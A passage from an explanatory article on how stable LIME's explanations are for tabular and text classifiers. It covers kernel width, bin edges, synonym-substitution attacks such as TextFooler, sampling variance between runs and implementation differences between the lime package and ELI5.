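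The weight is negative below that width and positive above it. It is about −0.11 times the model's coefficient at a width of 0.5, +0.13 times at a width of 1, and +0.43 times with an unlimited kernel. It turns negative because the applicant is near the top of the bin. A narrow kernel gives weight mainly to nearby samples, and most of those outside the bin are just above it, so an income inside the bin looks low. The kernel width caused the same kind of reversal for "good" in "not good", but here the model is linear and has no interactions between features.

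As on text, more samples don't remove the effect of the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. But at the width that makes a feature's weight vanish, more samples only bring the estimated weight closer to zero.

That analysis used a simplified version of LIME's weighting. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) extended it to the default implementation and found that weights can still cancel at some kernel widths. They also proved that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which bins the applicant's values fall into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, while two on opposite sides of a bin edge can get completely different ones.

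This makes the continuity test hard to interpret for LIME on tabular data. Suppose two applicants are 0.001 apart with a bin edge between them, and their explanations differ by 0.2. The ratio is then 200. Without an edge nearby, and with enough samples, the ratio would be zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the original LIME package, which sorts numbers into bins by default, so some of their largest ratios may reflect where the bin edges were.

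*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses C-LIME, a variant for continuous inputs that doesn't use bins. It proves that C-LIME's continuity ratio is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the samples around the input. Halving the spread doubles this limit, so more local explanations have a weaker guarantee of stability.

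On real data, the kernel width can change explanations considerably. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest's prediction on a standard wine dataset. At a width of 0.1, every feature had a weight of zero. The kernel was so narrow that it effectively left only samples in the same bins as the original, so the surrogate had no changes in the features to learn from. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

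### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies give a better idea of how much LIME's explanations vary between runs under ordinary conditions. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the runs rank the superpixels in the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. LIME averaged 0.889 over the ten most important superpixels. With ten runs, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between any two of them, so most of the order stayed the same between runs.

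Two choices in the test made a high stability score more likely. Lindl and colleagues divided each photograph into superpixels once and used the same division for all ten runs, so that step added no variation. They also picked the top ten superpixels by average weight across all the runs and compared only the order among those ten. If another superpixel entered the top ten in a single run, the score would not directly reflect it.

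Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME the least stable method on images, but they changed the image and looked for the worst result. Lindl and colleagues kept the image the same and averaged their results, so their figure is consistent with that finding. LIME's explanations can be fairly repeatable on one image and still change a lot when the image changes.

Lindl and colleagues also tested two variants of LIME that fill the missing patches with realistic content from an image generator instead of a flat colour. Both were less stable than LIME, scoring 0.852 for their own method, LILI, and 0.723 for an older one, LIME-G. They suspect this is because the generated content depends on which other patches are missing, whereas LIME always covers a given patch with the same colour. But as in the comparison with logistic regression and naive Bayes, the most stable method was not the most accurate.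 LIME came last on a measure of quality that checks whether the network can still recognise the object from a small crop around the highlighted area. In one photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME did not with any of eight ways of choosing the flat colour.

For tables, Văduva and colleagues propose the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), which measures the effect of small errors in business data. They add random noise to each number in proportion to its size, so that an income of 50,000 moves more than an income of 20,000, and explain the altered copies. A change in the weight of the top feature counts fully, a change in the second counts half as much, a change in the third counts a third as much, and so on. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5% of the total instead of the 25% that they would have if all features counted equally. The index is

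CIES = 1 − (average weighted change) / (weighted size of the original explanation)

with any negative result set to zero. Applying this to the two neighbours in the loan example shows how it differs from the continuity test. Income came first in the original explanation, so it counts for 2/3 and debt for 1/3. The original explanation has a weighted size of 2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.467. The weighted changes are 0.333 for the neighbour with the reversed explanation and 0.067 for the other, which average 0.2. CIES is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.467, or about 0.57. The continuity test gave 10 because of a single bad neighbour, while CIES averages the bad one with the good one.

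An average is probably more useful to a company that wants to know how ordinary data errors affect its explanations, and a maximum to someone worried about deliberate manipulation. CIES also divides by the size of the original explanation, so a method doesn't look less stable just because its weights are larger.

Văduva and colleagues tested the index on data about customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, with four kinds of tree-based model. They report that it separates stable from unstable explanations better than a version that counts all features equally, with p < 0.01 in all 24 configurations. This supports the index less than it seems to, because a score that spreads cases further apart isn't necessarily a better measure of credibility, and giving most of the weight to the top features is a judgement about what users care about. The interviews in which data scientists said they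 mainly look at the top few features are better support for that weighting.

### What the tests assume

The continuity test and CIES both require numerical inputs. A tester can raise an income by 1% or make a pixel one level brighter, and so can choose how small a change to make and measure exactly how far apart the two inputs are. The ratio L is undefined without that distance, which is its denominator.

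These tests also assume that both explanations cover the same features. For example, a tester can subtract the weight of income in one explanation from its weight in the other only because both include income. Repeated runs on the same input need no distance between inputs, but VSI, CSI and Kendall's W still match features by identity. Lindl and colleagues had to keep the superpixels fixed for that reason. Repeated runs on one text meet this condition because the words stay the same. But replacing "film" with "movie" removes one feature and adds another, and the replacement cannot be made in steps of 1%.

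## Why is stability harder to test on text?

To test stability under rewording, a researcher needs a second text that differs slightly from the first but has the same meaning and gets the same prediction. In tabular data, adding 1% to an income almost always gives a suitable second input. For text, researchers have borrowed methods from adversarial attacks, which alter an input to make a classifier misclassify it. These methods often change the text's meaning, which can be a good reason for the explanation to change.

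### The smallest possible change

Short of a misspelling, the smallest change to a text is usually one word, which is a larger share of a shorter text. Burger and colleagues tested LIME on film reviews averaging 230 words, descriptions of symptoms averaging 29, and texts from a gender-bias dataset averaging 11. One word is 0.4% of the average review but 9% of the average text from the gender-bias dataset.

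Counting changed words doesn't measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an altered image can look exactly like the original, but two different texts can always be told apart. In one of their examples, a line of Shakespeare loses its meaning when "summer's day" becomes "winter's day". In another, a classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, rates "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When "film" becomes "films", the rating changes to positive.

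### Neighbours that are not synonyms

Burger and colleagues find replacement words much as TextFooler does, a program that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find the ones that matter most to a classifier's prediction, then replaces those one at a time until the prediction changes. Burger and colleagues instead try to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

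Both programs look for replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a long list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so "good" and "bad" can end up close together. To prevent this, both programs use a "counter-fitted" embedding, adjusted to pull known synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours and discards any whose cosine similarity to the word is below a threshold.

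The adjustment works well for antonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well similarity in this embedding separates true synonyms from other words, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms of the word in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.43, so a higher threshold tends to keep these forms over real synonyms.

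Chiang and Lee also took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories and sorted the 30 nearest neighbours of each:

| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in a different sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| Anything else | 27.22 |

An average of 0.22 means that at least 78% of the words had no synonym in the right sense among their neighbours. This figure probably makes the embedding look worse than it is, because Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lists it as one, and they had nobody check whether any of the 27 remaining words would be a suitable replacement.

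Many neighbours are related to the original word without being antonyms or synonyms, so the adjustment is not designed to separate them. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) gives an example in which a patient reports a red, itchy rash with silvery scales on the back, elbows and knees. The search replaced "knees" with "hips". The new text satisfied every constraint but described a different rash. Where a rash appears can matter to a diagnosis, so a faithful explanation might well change.

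### Grammar and context

Even a real synonym can be wrong for its sentence. "Recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", but only the first fits "I highly recommend it". PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements directly from WordNet, does not check which sense fits. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 of its replacements and found that about 20% had the right sense and 75% had a different one.

Researchers use several safeguards to catch bad replacements. One is part-of-speech matching, where a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and rejects any replacement with a different label. This should stop a noun from replacing a verb, but the labels can be wrong. Jin and colleagues report that "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can also be a noun. A replacement can also have the right label and a similar meaning but still be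 unidiomatic, as when "agony" replaces "pain" in "pain reliever".

Another safeguard compares whole sentences. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the test rejects the new version if the two lists are too different. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder for this. Chiang and Lee found that such encoders mostly measure how many words two sentences share. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after ten words were replaced with random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set the threshold at 0.85 or lower. In tests of explanations, the encoder often has little influence on the choice of words. Burger and Walter say that researchers generally apply this check only to the finished text, because the search already takes so much computation.

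Limiting the number of replaced words is meant to keep the new text close to the original. Burger and colleagues give their limit as 10% of the words, but as 20% in their appendix, with at least three replacements always allowed. For an 11-word text, both limits allow three replacements, which is more than a quarter of the words.

Lastly, the prediction must stay the same, which in these tests means that the classifier must choose the same category, even if the probability changes. A review whose probability of being negative falls from 0.99 to 0.55 still passes, although the classifier has clearly responded to the change.

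*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) shows how a text can degrade despite these safeguards. A patient with headaches writes about trying "over-the-counter pain relievers" that "don't seem to help much". The search lowered the similarity between the two explanations to 60% just by changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". It replaced seven words to lower the similarity to 30%, so that the patient has "been assuming headaches" and the relievers "don't appears to aiding much". Larger changes in the explanation generally took more replacements, so the texts that show the most instability are also likely to be the most garbled.

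Some replacements keep the meaning. Burger and Walter also report "really sick" becoming "truly sick" and "good job" becoming "nice job". In the example of the patient with the rash, a second search method kept "knees" and changed "covered" to "encompassed", which is awkward but harmless.

### Do people think the meaning survives?

When Jin and colleagues introduced the TextFooler attack, they had two native English speakers compare 100 film-review sentences with their altered versions. The average score was 0.91, with "similar" counted as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. Morris and colleagues object to asking about similarity, because people may call two passages similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler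 averaged 3.28 and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both well below 4, the score for "agree".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowd workers one replacement at a time, highlighted within a short stretch of text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study in which 378 people labelled original and altered reviews as positive or negative. The verdict on TextFooler depends heavily on the question:

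| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether the two sentences are similar | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning of the passage | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one change preserves the meaning of a fragment | 24% of changes above 5 out of 7 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the review is positive or negative | 85.9% correct, against 88.8% for originals |

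Different settings may explain part of the gap. Jin and colleagues report a word-similarity threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, while Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both report 0.5, which allows less similar replacements. But the results are also compatible, because an altered review can keep its sentiment without keeping its meaning. A test of LIME needs the meaning to stay the same, because if a review stays negative but its complaints change, a faithful explanation should change too.

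Of the other eight attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, six did worse than TextFooler and two did slightly better. Across all nine, people labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. The researchers describe the other 28% as texts that people would class differently from the original, but people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found a milder effect when a single word was replaced with a synonym. After the replacement, annotators judged the sentiment to be the same for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts that an attack had already altered.

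Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how often a successful attack preserves meaning throughout. If q is the share of single changes that people accept and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, their estimate is

Σᵢ p(i) qⁱ

At q = 0.24, 5.8% of texts with two changes pass, and 1.4% of texts with three. Overall, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning, and around 1% for the worst of the four attacks they studied. They treat the changes as independent and argue that this makes the estimate generous. It could also make the estimate too low, because some texts are probably easier to reword than others. If half the texts had an acceptance rate of 0.48 and the rest had zero, the average would still be 0.24, but 11.5% of texts with two changes would pass, rather than 5.8%.

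These figures come from attacks on predictions, which replace the words that matter most to the classifier. Tests of LIME leave the top-ranked words alone, so their texts may be better. Burger and colleagues did not report human ratings, but they reported an average sentence similarity of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the dataset and classifier. Morris and colleagues found that people generally agreed the meaning was the same only when sentence similarity was at least 0.98 and word similarity at least 0.90. The two studies may not have measured similarity over the same length of text, but the gap is large. Burger and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. For film reviews explained with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it rose from 33 to 67.

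Stricter thresholds produce better but far fewer texts. When Morris and colleagues applied theirs to TextFooler and added a grammar checker, average ratings rose to about 4 on all three datasets, but the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 14% on IMDB film reviews and from 93% to 5% on Yelp business reviews. The texts could still contain grammatical errors, because the checker found only 0.97 errors per text when Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form. A researcher testing LIME therefore has to choose between many pairs of texts that often differ in meaning and a few that mostly don't.

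### Two lists with different words

Even a perfect replacement makes explanations harder to compare. LIME might rank "good" first and "film" second for "The film was good", and "good" first and "movie" second for "The movie was good". The top-2 overlap is then only one half, though only the name of one feature has changed. A researcher could count "film" and "movie" as the same feature, which brings the overlap back to 1, but doing the same for "knees" and "hips" would hide a real difference.

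Burger and colleagues leave the words at the top of the original explanation unchanged, so the search can't alter the list simply by replacing its most important words. As a result, their test doesn't show what happens when someone rewords the part of the text that matters most to the prediction.

A protected word can still change rank for a good reason. In a short text about dogs, Burger and Walter's search changed "play tennis" to "toy tennis". "Tennis" rose from seventh place to first, and its weight went from 0.04 to 3.04. The original text also mentions fetching balls, so the new phrase might suggest a dog's toy more than a sport. If the classifier's output reflected that change in meaning, LIME's explanation should have changed too.

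The replacement may also be a word that the text already contains. In a post from a hate-speech dataset, Burger and colleagues changed "think" to "thinking", which also appeared earlier in the sentence. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so it treats the two as one feature, and the list has one fewer item. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first, perhaps partly because of this merger. If a classifier added 0.1 to its score for "think" and 0.1 for each "thinking", LIME would give the merged feature a weight of 0.2, even though each occurrence would still add only 0.1.

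### Texts with holes

Stability is also harder to test on text because LIME's average sample is missing about half of the original words, while a classifier normally learns from complete texts. A rewording test checks that the classifier gives the original and reworded texts the same category, but the explanation depends on the classifier's outputs for thousands of fragments. If the classifier responds differently to "film was" and "movie was", the two explanations will differ even if "movie" is a perfect replacement for "film" and LIME takes unlimited samples.

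An experiment by Hauser and colleagues suggests that classifiers can behave erratically on texts unlike their training data. The researchers retrained BERT on its usual data plus copies in which they had replaced important words with neighbours from the embedding. The success rate of TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, fell from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews and from 85% to 52% on news. Those texts contained odd words, whereas LIME's fragments have words missing, so the result applies to LIME only by analogy.

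### Paraphrasing whole sentences

Rewriting the whole sentence could avoid many of the problems with grammar and context. In 2018, before TextFooler, LIME's creators published a method that derives rewording rules from back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back. According to Jin and colleagues, human raters preferred the results to rewordings that people had written. Morris and colleagues expected better paraphrasing models to allow tests to go beyond swapping synonyms, but noted that nobody yet knew how BERT would handle paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

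Language models are not automatically better at preserving meaning. Two of the attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied, BERT-Attack and BAE, use BERT to predict which words would fit in a given position. Crowd workers rated only 7% and 3% of their replacements above 5 out of 7, compared with 24% for TextFooler. A word can fit a sentence and still reverse its meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in "The film was good". Current language models are much stronger than BERT and can follow an instruction to keep the meaning, so these figures are weak evidence of how well they would do. People would still need to check their paraphrases, because a changed meaning is harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in an awkward phrase like "agony relievers".

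Paraphrasing also makes explanations much harder to compare word by word. "The film was not very good" and "I found this movie disappointing" have no words in common, so their top-k overlap is zero whatever the classifier does. Matching words by meaning helps with "film" and "movie", but "disappointing" corresponds to "not very good" as a whole, and LIME divides the effect of that phrase among three words.

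Adding up the weights in each phrase does not always solve this. In the earlier example, the classifier gave "not good" a probability of 0.1 of being positive, and the empty text 0.5. With equal weights on all four versions, "not" got −0.5 and "good" got +0.1, which add up to −0.4. If the classifier also gives the one-word text "bad" a probability of 0.1, the weight of "bad" is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, the same total. But at LIME's default kernel width, "not" and "good" got −0.8 and −0.2, which add up to −1.0, while "bad" still gets −0.4. The explanations then differ in the size of the effect, although the classifier gives both texts the same probability and the calculation involves no random sampling.

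A language model could make a smaller change by replacing a single word with one that fits the sentence and keeps its meaning. Most words would then stay the same, so most of the two lists could still be compared directly.

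## How much does a text explanation change when LIME is run again?

Running LIME twice on the same text avoids most of the problems of rewording it, because the words and meaning stay the same. With the original lime package, any difference between the two word lists comes from random sampling.

### Why new samples give new weights

The classifier adds no randomness, because it gives a particular fragment the same probability on every run. Suppose it adds 0.3 when "good" is present and subtracts 0.2 when "dull" is present, whatever else the text contains. A surrogate model can then match every sample exactly, so almost any set of samples leads to the same two weights, apart from a tiny effect of LIME's penalty on large weights. The weights vary between runs only when a sum of word weights can't express what the classifier does. The surrogate then misses each sample by some amount, called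 the residual, and the residuals change when the samples change.

In an extreme example, the tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer* uses an artificial classifier that assigns a post to medicine if the post contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. Samples without "medication" therefore score 0 or 1 depending on whether their length is even or odd, which has the same effect on the fit as tossing a coin for each one. The explanation picked out "medication" but missed the rule about length.

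A simplified version of LIME gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the program deletes each word independently with probability one half and gives every sample the same weight. Suppose also that the residuals have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and no connection with which words are present. The standard error of a word's weight, which is the typical distance between its value in one run and the value it would have with unlimited samples, is then

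standard error = 2σ / √n

This is about 0.018 with 500 samples and 0.0057 with LIME's default of 5,000. Now take two words whose true weights are 0.10 and 0.09. Both estimates contain error, so the error in the difference between them is √2 times as large, and a run will sometimes rank the words in the wrong order:

| Number of samples (n) | Standard error of a weight | Chance that one run reverses the two words | Chance that two runs disagree about their order |
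|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.018 | 35% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 0.010 | 25% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.0057 | 11% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 0.0028 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

When LIME uses 500 samples, two runs agree about these words only slightly more often than they would by chance. Krishna and colleagues used that number of samples in their comparison of six explanation methods.

If the true weights were 0.05 apart instead of 0.01, a run with 5,000 samples would practically never reverse them. The ranking is therefore least stable among words with similar weights, and a long text has more of those. If neighbouring words in the ranking are 0.02 apart, a default run reverses a given pair less than 1% of the time. With ten times as many words over the same range, neighbours are only 0.002 apart, and a run reverses a given pair 40% of the time.

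LIME's actual errors are larger than this for the same residuals. LIME sets the number of deletions before selecting which words to delete, so a sample that keeps one word tends to keep many others, which makes the effects of different words harder to separate. The kernel's unequal weights also mean that 5,000 samples provide less information than 5,000 equally weighted ones. For a long text, the sampling rule and default kernel that Mardaoui and Garreau describe give a standard error about 1.4 times as large. The chance of reversing the two words at 5,000 samples rises from 11% to 19%, and nearly a third of pairs of runs put them in opposite orders.

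The spread of 0.2 is an assumption, but a user can estimate the actual spread from the R² that the lime package reports. If the classifier's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4 across the samples and R² is 0.75, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. A classifier whose output is close to a sum of word effects has smaller residuals and steadier explanations. The estimate is rough because real residuals usually depend on which words are present. The final refit on ten words also adds some variation, because changing the tenth word shifts the weights of the other nine.

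### Measurements on real classifiers

For their baseline, Burger and colleagues explained texts with n from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the results with an explanation at n = 5,000. The mean similarity was 82.0% for the short texts about gender bias, 84.0% for symptom descriptions and 71.5% for film reviews.

What these percentages mean depends on the similarity measure, which they don't name for this experiment. Their main measure is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which scores two ranked lists from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to agreement near the top. A parameter p between 0 and 1 sets how much. If two lists have different words in first place, their RBO can't exceed p, and it equals p if the lists differ only in the order of the first two words. Burger and colleagues use a smaller p for shorter texts, so exchanging the top two words costs far more in a short text than in a film review. If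 they used the same values here, the means put these limits on how often the top word changed:

| Texts | Average length in words | Mean similarity | p | RBO if only the top two words swap | Highest possible share of comparisons with a different top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 0.32 | 32% | 26% |
| Symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 0.49 | 49% | 31% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 0.75 | 75% | No limit |

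On this reading, LIME usually kept the same top word for the shorter texts. For film reviews, the average change was slightly worse than a swap of the top two words. This fits the expectation that long texts have more words with nearly equal weights.

These figures reflect changes in n as well as the variation between repeat runs. In the simplified case, the typical gap between a word's weight at n = 1,000 and at n = 5,000 is √3, or about 1.7, times the gap between two runs at 5,000. The gap between 7,000 and 5,000 is slightly smaller than the gap between two runs at 5,000. Averaging over the whole range therefore probably overstates how much an explanation changes when someone runs LIME again at the default n. A baseline in the same paper's rewording experiment keeps n fixed, so it is closer to a true repeat run.

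In the first version of their paper, Burger and colleagues varied the random seed. They took an arbitrary text from each of two datasets, one of film reviews and one of hate-speech tweets averaging 14 words, and explained it with two seeds at sample sizes from 1,000 to 10,000. They used RBO with p = 0.8 to measure each explanation's similarity to the one at 5,000 samples. The mean similarity for a simple neural network was 81.7% on the tweet and 80.6% on the review. It was 80.2% for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on the tweet and 67.1% for BERT on the review. Swapping only the first two words would give 80%, so most of these averages correspond to a modest change near the top of the list.

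These figures combine both seeds and all the sample sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of a new seed either. BERT may score lower because its behaviour on fragments is harder to express as a sum of word weights, but with only one arbitrary text per dataset, the text could easily matter as much as the classifier.

Burger and colleagues concluded from this first version that 5,000 samples suit texts of short to moderate length. In the final version, they used the newer measurements to choose fewer samples and save computing time, with 4,500 for film reviews, 2,500 for symptoms and 1,500 for gender bias. In the simplified case, sampling error is 1.8 times as large at 1,500 samples as at 5,000. Using fewer samples may do little harm for an 11-word text, which has few words to put in the wrong order, but it makes the baseline noisier.

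### Differences between implementations

A further complication is that Burger and colleagues used TextExplainer, the LIME implementation in the ELI5 library, instead of the lime package. TextExplainer builds its surrogate quite differently. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME's variants, but the question in its title also applies to programs that claim to follow the original algorithm.

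In ELI5's source code, TextExplainer uses a logistic regression instead of the lime package's linear formula. The regression adds up the word weights to get a score, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The linear surrogate in the earlier "not good" example gave the empty text a probability of 1.1, which is impossible with a logistic regression. The weights are also on a different scale. In ELI5's tutorial, the highlighted words in a post about kidney stones contribute 5.9 to the score for medicine, whereas a word weight of 0.14 in the lime package means 14 percentage points of probability.

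| | lime package | ELI5's TextExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | Ridge regression | Logistic regression with a mixed penalty (elastic net) |
| Features | Single words | Single words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Deletions | All occurrences of a word together | Separate occurrences in about 70% of samples, all occurrences together in the rest |
| Weight of a sample missing half the words | 0.50 | 0.71 |
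| Weight of a sample missing nine-tenths | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Share of samples used to fit the surrogate | All | 70% |
| Order of the list | By size of weight, ignoring the sign | From most in favour of the predicted category to most against |

According to ELI5's documentation, TextExplainer weights each sample by its cosine similarity to the original text. The lime package instead converts the cosine distance into a weight with an exponential kernel, which gives much less weight to samples with many words deleted. ELI5's default explanation is therefore less local, and it has no kernel width unless the user sets an optional parameter.

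TextExplainer also has sources of random variation that the lime package lacks. It holds back a random 30% of the samples to test the surrogate, so a run with n = 5,000 trains the surrogate on only 3,500. Its logistic regression needs definite labels instead of probabilities, so it makes about ten copies of each sample and draws their labels at random. A sample with a probability of 0.5 might get four positive labels on one run and seven on the next. The average of ten such labels is typically off by 0.16, almost as large as the residual spread of 0.2 in the simplified case. ELI5 then fits the surrogate by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after one sample at a time in random order and stops at an approximate solution.

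Using pairs of words as features could add to the variation. The pair "kidney stones" is a feature alongside "kidney" and "stones", and it is present only when both words are. Two runs could divide the same effect differently among these three features and still fit the classifier about equally well.

On the other hand, ELI5's flatter weighting lets more samples influence the fit, which reduces sampling error. It's therefore hard to say whether the lime package would have scored higher or lower on the same texts. Burger and colleagues' percentages come from ELI5's version of LIME and are only indirect evidence about the lime package.

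Other toolkits run the lime package underneath but make further changes. DIANNA handles repeated words differently. By default, ferret masks removed tokens instead of deleting them and sets only a maximum of 5,000 samples.

### What the weights converge to

With enough samples, the variation between repeat runs disappears, and Mardaoui and Garreau worked out which values the lime package's weights approach. Their formula covers any kernel width, but it is easiest to read when the width is unlimited and the text has many distinct words. The weight of word j is then approximately

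βⱼ ≈ 3 (Fⱼ − F̄)

where Fⱼ is the classifier's average output over samples that keep word j, and F̄ is the average of these values over all the words in the text. A word gets a large weight if the samples that contain it score higher than samples that contain some other word.

A classifier might output 1 if a review contains "food" and 0 otherwise. Its output averages 1 over samples that keep "food" and 2/3 over samples that keep some other given word, because those samples tend to have few deletions and so usually keep "food" too. LIME therefore correctly gives "food" a weight of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word a weight close to 0.

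Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the limiting explanation of a sum of classifiers is the sum of their limiting explanations. This makes it easier to analyse larger models built from simpler ones, such as a random forest, which averages decision trees.

The factor of 1.36 in LIME's weights for a linear classifier on TF-IDF features arises because TF-IDF vectors are rescaled to a fixed length. When LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining ones rise. A remaining word has on average 1.22 times its original value, or 1.15 times in samples that also keep a particular other word. The formula combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. The factor is about the same for every word as long as no word dominates the text, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

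Besides the linear classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau checked the theory on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a Yelp review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They again ran LIME 100 times on the same text with the same settings. At the default settings, the weights for a review with 35 distinct words clustered around the predicted values. They varied widely with only 50 samples and were even closer to the predictions with 8,000.

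A narrow kernel also spread the weights out more, as expected when fewer samples count. Lengthening the text had no visible effect on the accuracy of the predictions, so the theorem's guarantee is probably far too pessimistic, at least for simple classifiers. These tests left out the step that cuts the list to ten words, and none of the classifiers was a neural network, so they don't establish how stable a default explanation of BERT is.

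### Why convergence doesn't make an explanation faithful

More samples can't fix every flaw in a LIME explanation, as the same decision tree shows. Given a review containing "food", "about" and "everything", the tree finds "food" and outputs 1 without checking for the other two words. A faithful explanation of how it reached that output would credit only "food". By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, with an infinitely wide kernel and a long text, LIME's weights approach 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything". The last two get credit because LIME removes "food" from many samples, and the tree's output for those samples does depend on them. More samples would only bring their estimated weights closer to 0.2.

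The limit also changes with the kernel width. At the default width, "food" gets a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.7. As the kernel narrows, the weight of "food" falls towards zero, because deleting only that word from the full review leaves "about" and "everything" in place and the output stays at 1. When Mardaoui and Garreau tested this tree at widths of 0.05 and 0.35, the order of the words stayed the same, but in another of their documents the weight of "came" changed sign.

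For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives a weight of zero to any column the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau report that they couldn't prove the same for words in a text, even with a simplified formula. In the cases they solved, the words the classifier ignored had small weights, so the lack of a proof may be a minor problem in practice.

A surrogate can also use the wrong kind of feature. ELI5's tutorial trains a classifier on fragments of four or five characters, then explains it by deleting whole words. The resulting explanation differs from the correct one, which is available for this classifier. Yet the highlighted words look reasonable, and the surrogate predicts the same category as the classifier for 92% of the held-out samples, with samples closer to the original text given more weight. Taking more samples wouldn't fix this, because deleting whole words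 can't show that only part of "medication" matters.

When ELI5 deletes single characters instead, it detects that the first part of "medication" matters, but the rest of the explanation is noisy, and agreement falls to 56% with 5,000 samples. Agreement rises to 86% with 50,000 samples, but explaining one post then takes longer than training the classifier did. The tutorial suggests that a few hundred samples may be enough when a classifier treats words separately, while character-level explanations may need hundreds of thousands.

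A good score for the surrogate is also weak reassurance. ELI5's documentation warns that the score may be high because the samples are too easy or too similar. When the tutorial limits deletions to three characters per sample, the surrogate and the classifier agree on the category 99.9% of the time, mainly because nearly every sample still belongs to medicine. The surrogate's probabilities, however, are far from the classifier's.

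## Can rewording a text change its explanation but not its prediction?

Several teams have shown that replacing a few words can change a text's explanation without changing the classifier's prediction. LIME can also give different explanations for the same unedited text, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the new words.

### ExplainFooler

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME and integrated gradients with a program called ExplainFooler. Like TextFooler, it starts with the words that matter most to the prediction and tries up to 50 replacements for each from a counter-fitted embedding. It rejects any that change the predicted category, explains each remaining version of the text, and keeps the one whose explanation differs most from that of the original text. It stops once it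 has replaced half of the words.

Sinha and colleagues measured the difference by the straight-line distance between the two lists of word weights, and by the change in "location of mass", the average position of the words in the sentence, weighted by their importance. If all the weight moves from the second word to the sixth, the location of mass moves by four positions.

They tested DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a version of BERT retrained on adversarial examples. The table shows LIME's results on sentences from film reviews when the search used straight-line distance. Each figure is the average rank correlation between the old and new explanations, which is 1 if the words keep the same order. The "random" columns give the results when the program chose randomly among the acceptable replacements.

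| Share of words replaced | DistilBERT, searched | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, searched | RoBERTa, random | Retrained BERT, searched | Retrained BERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
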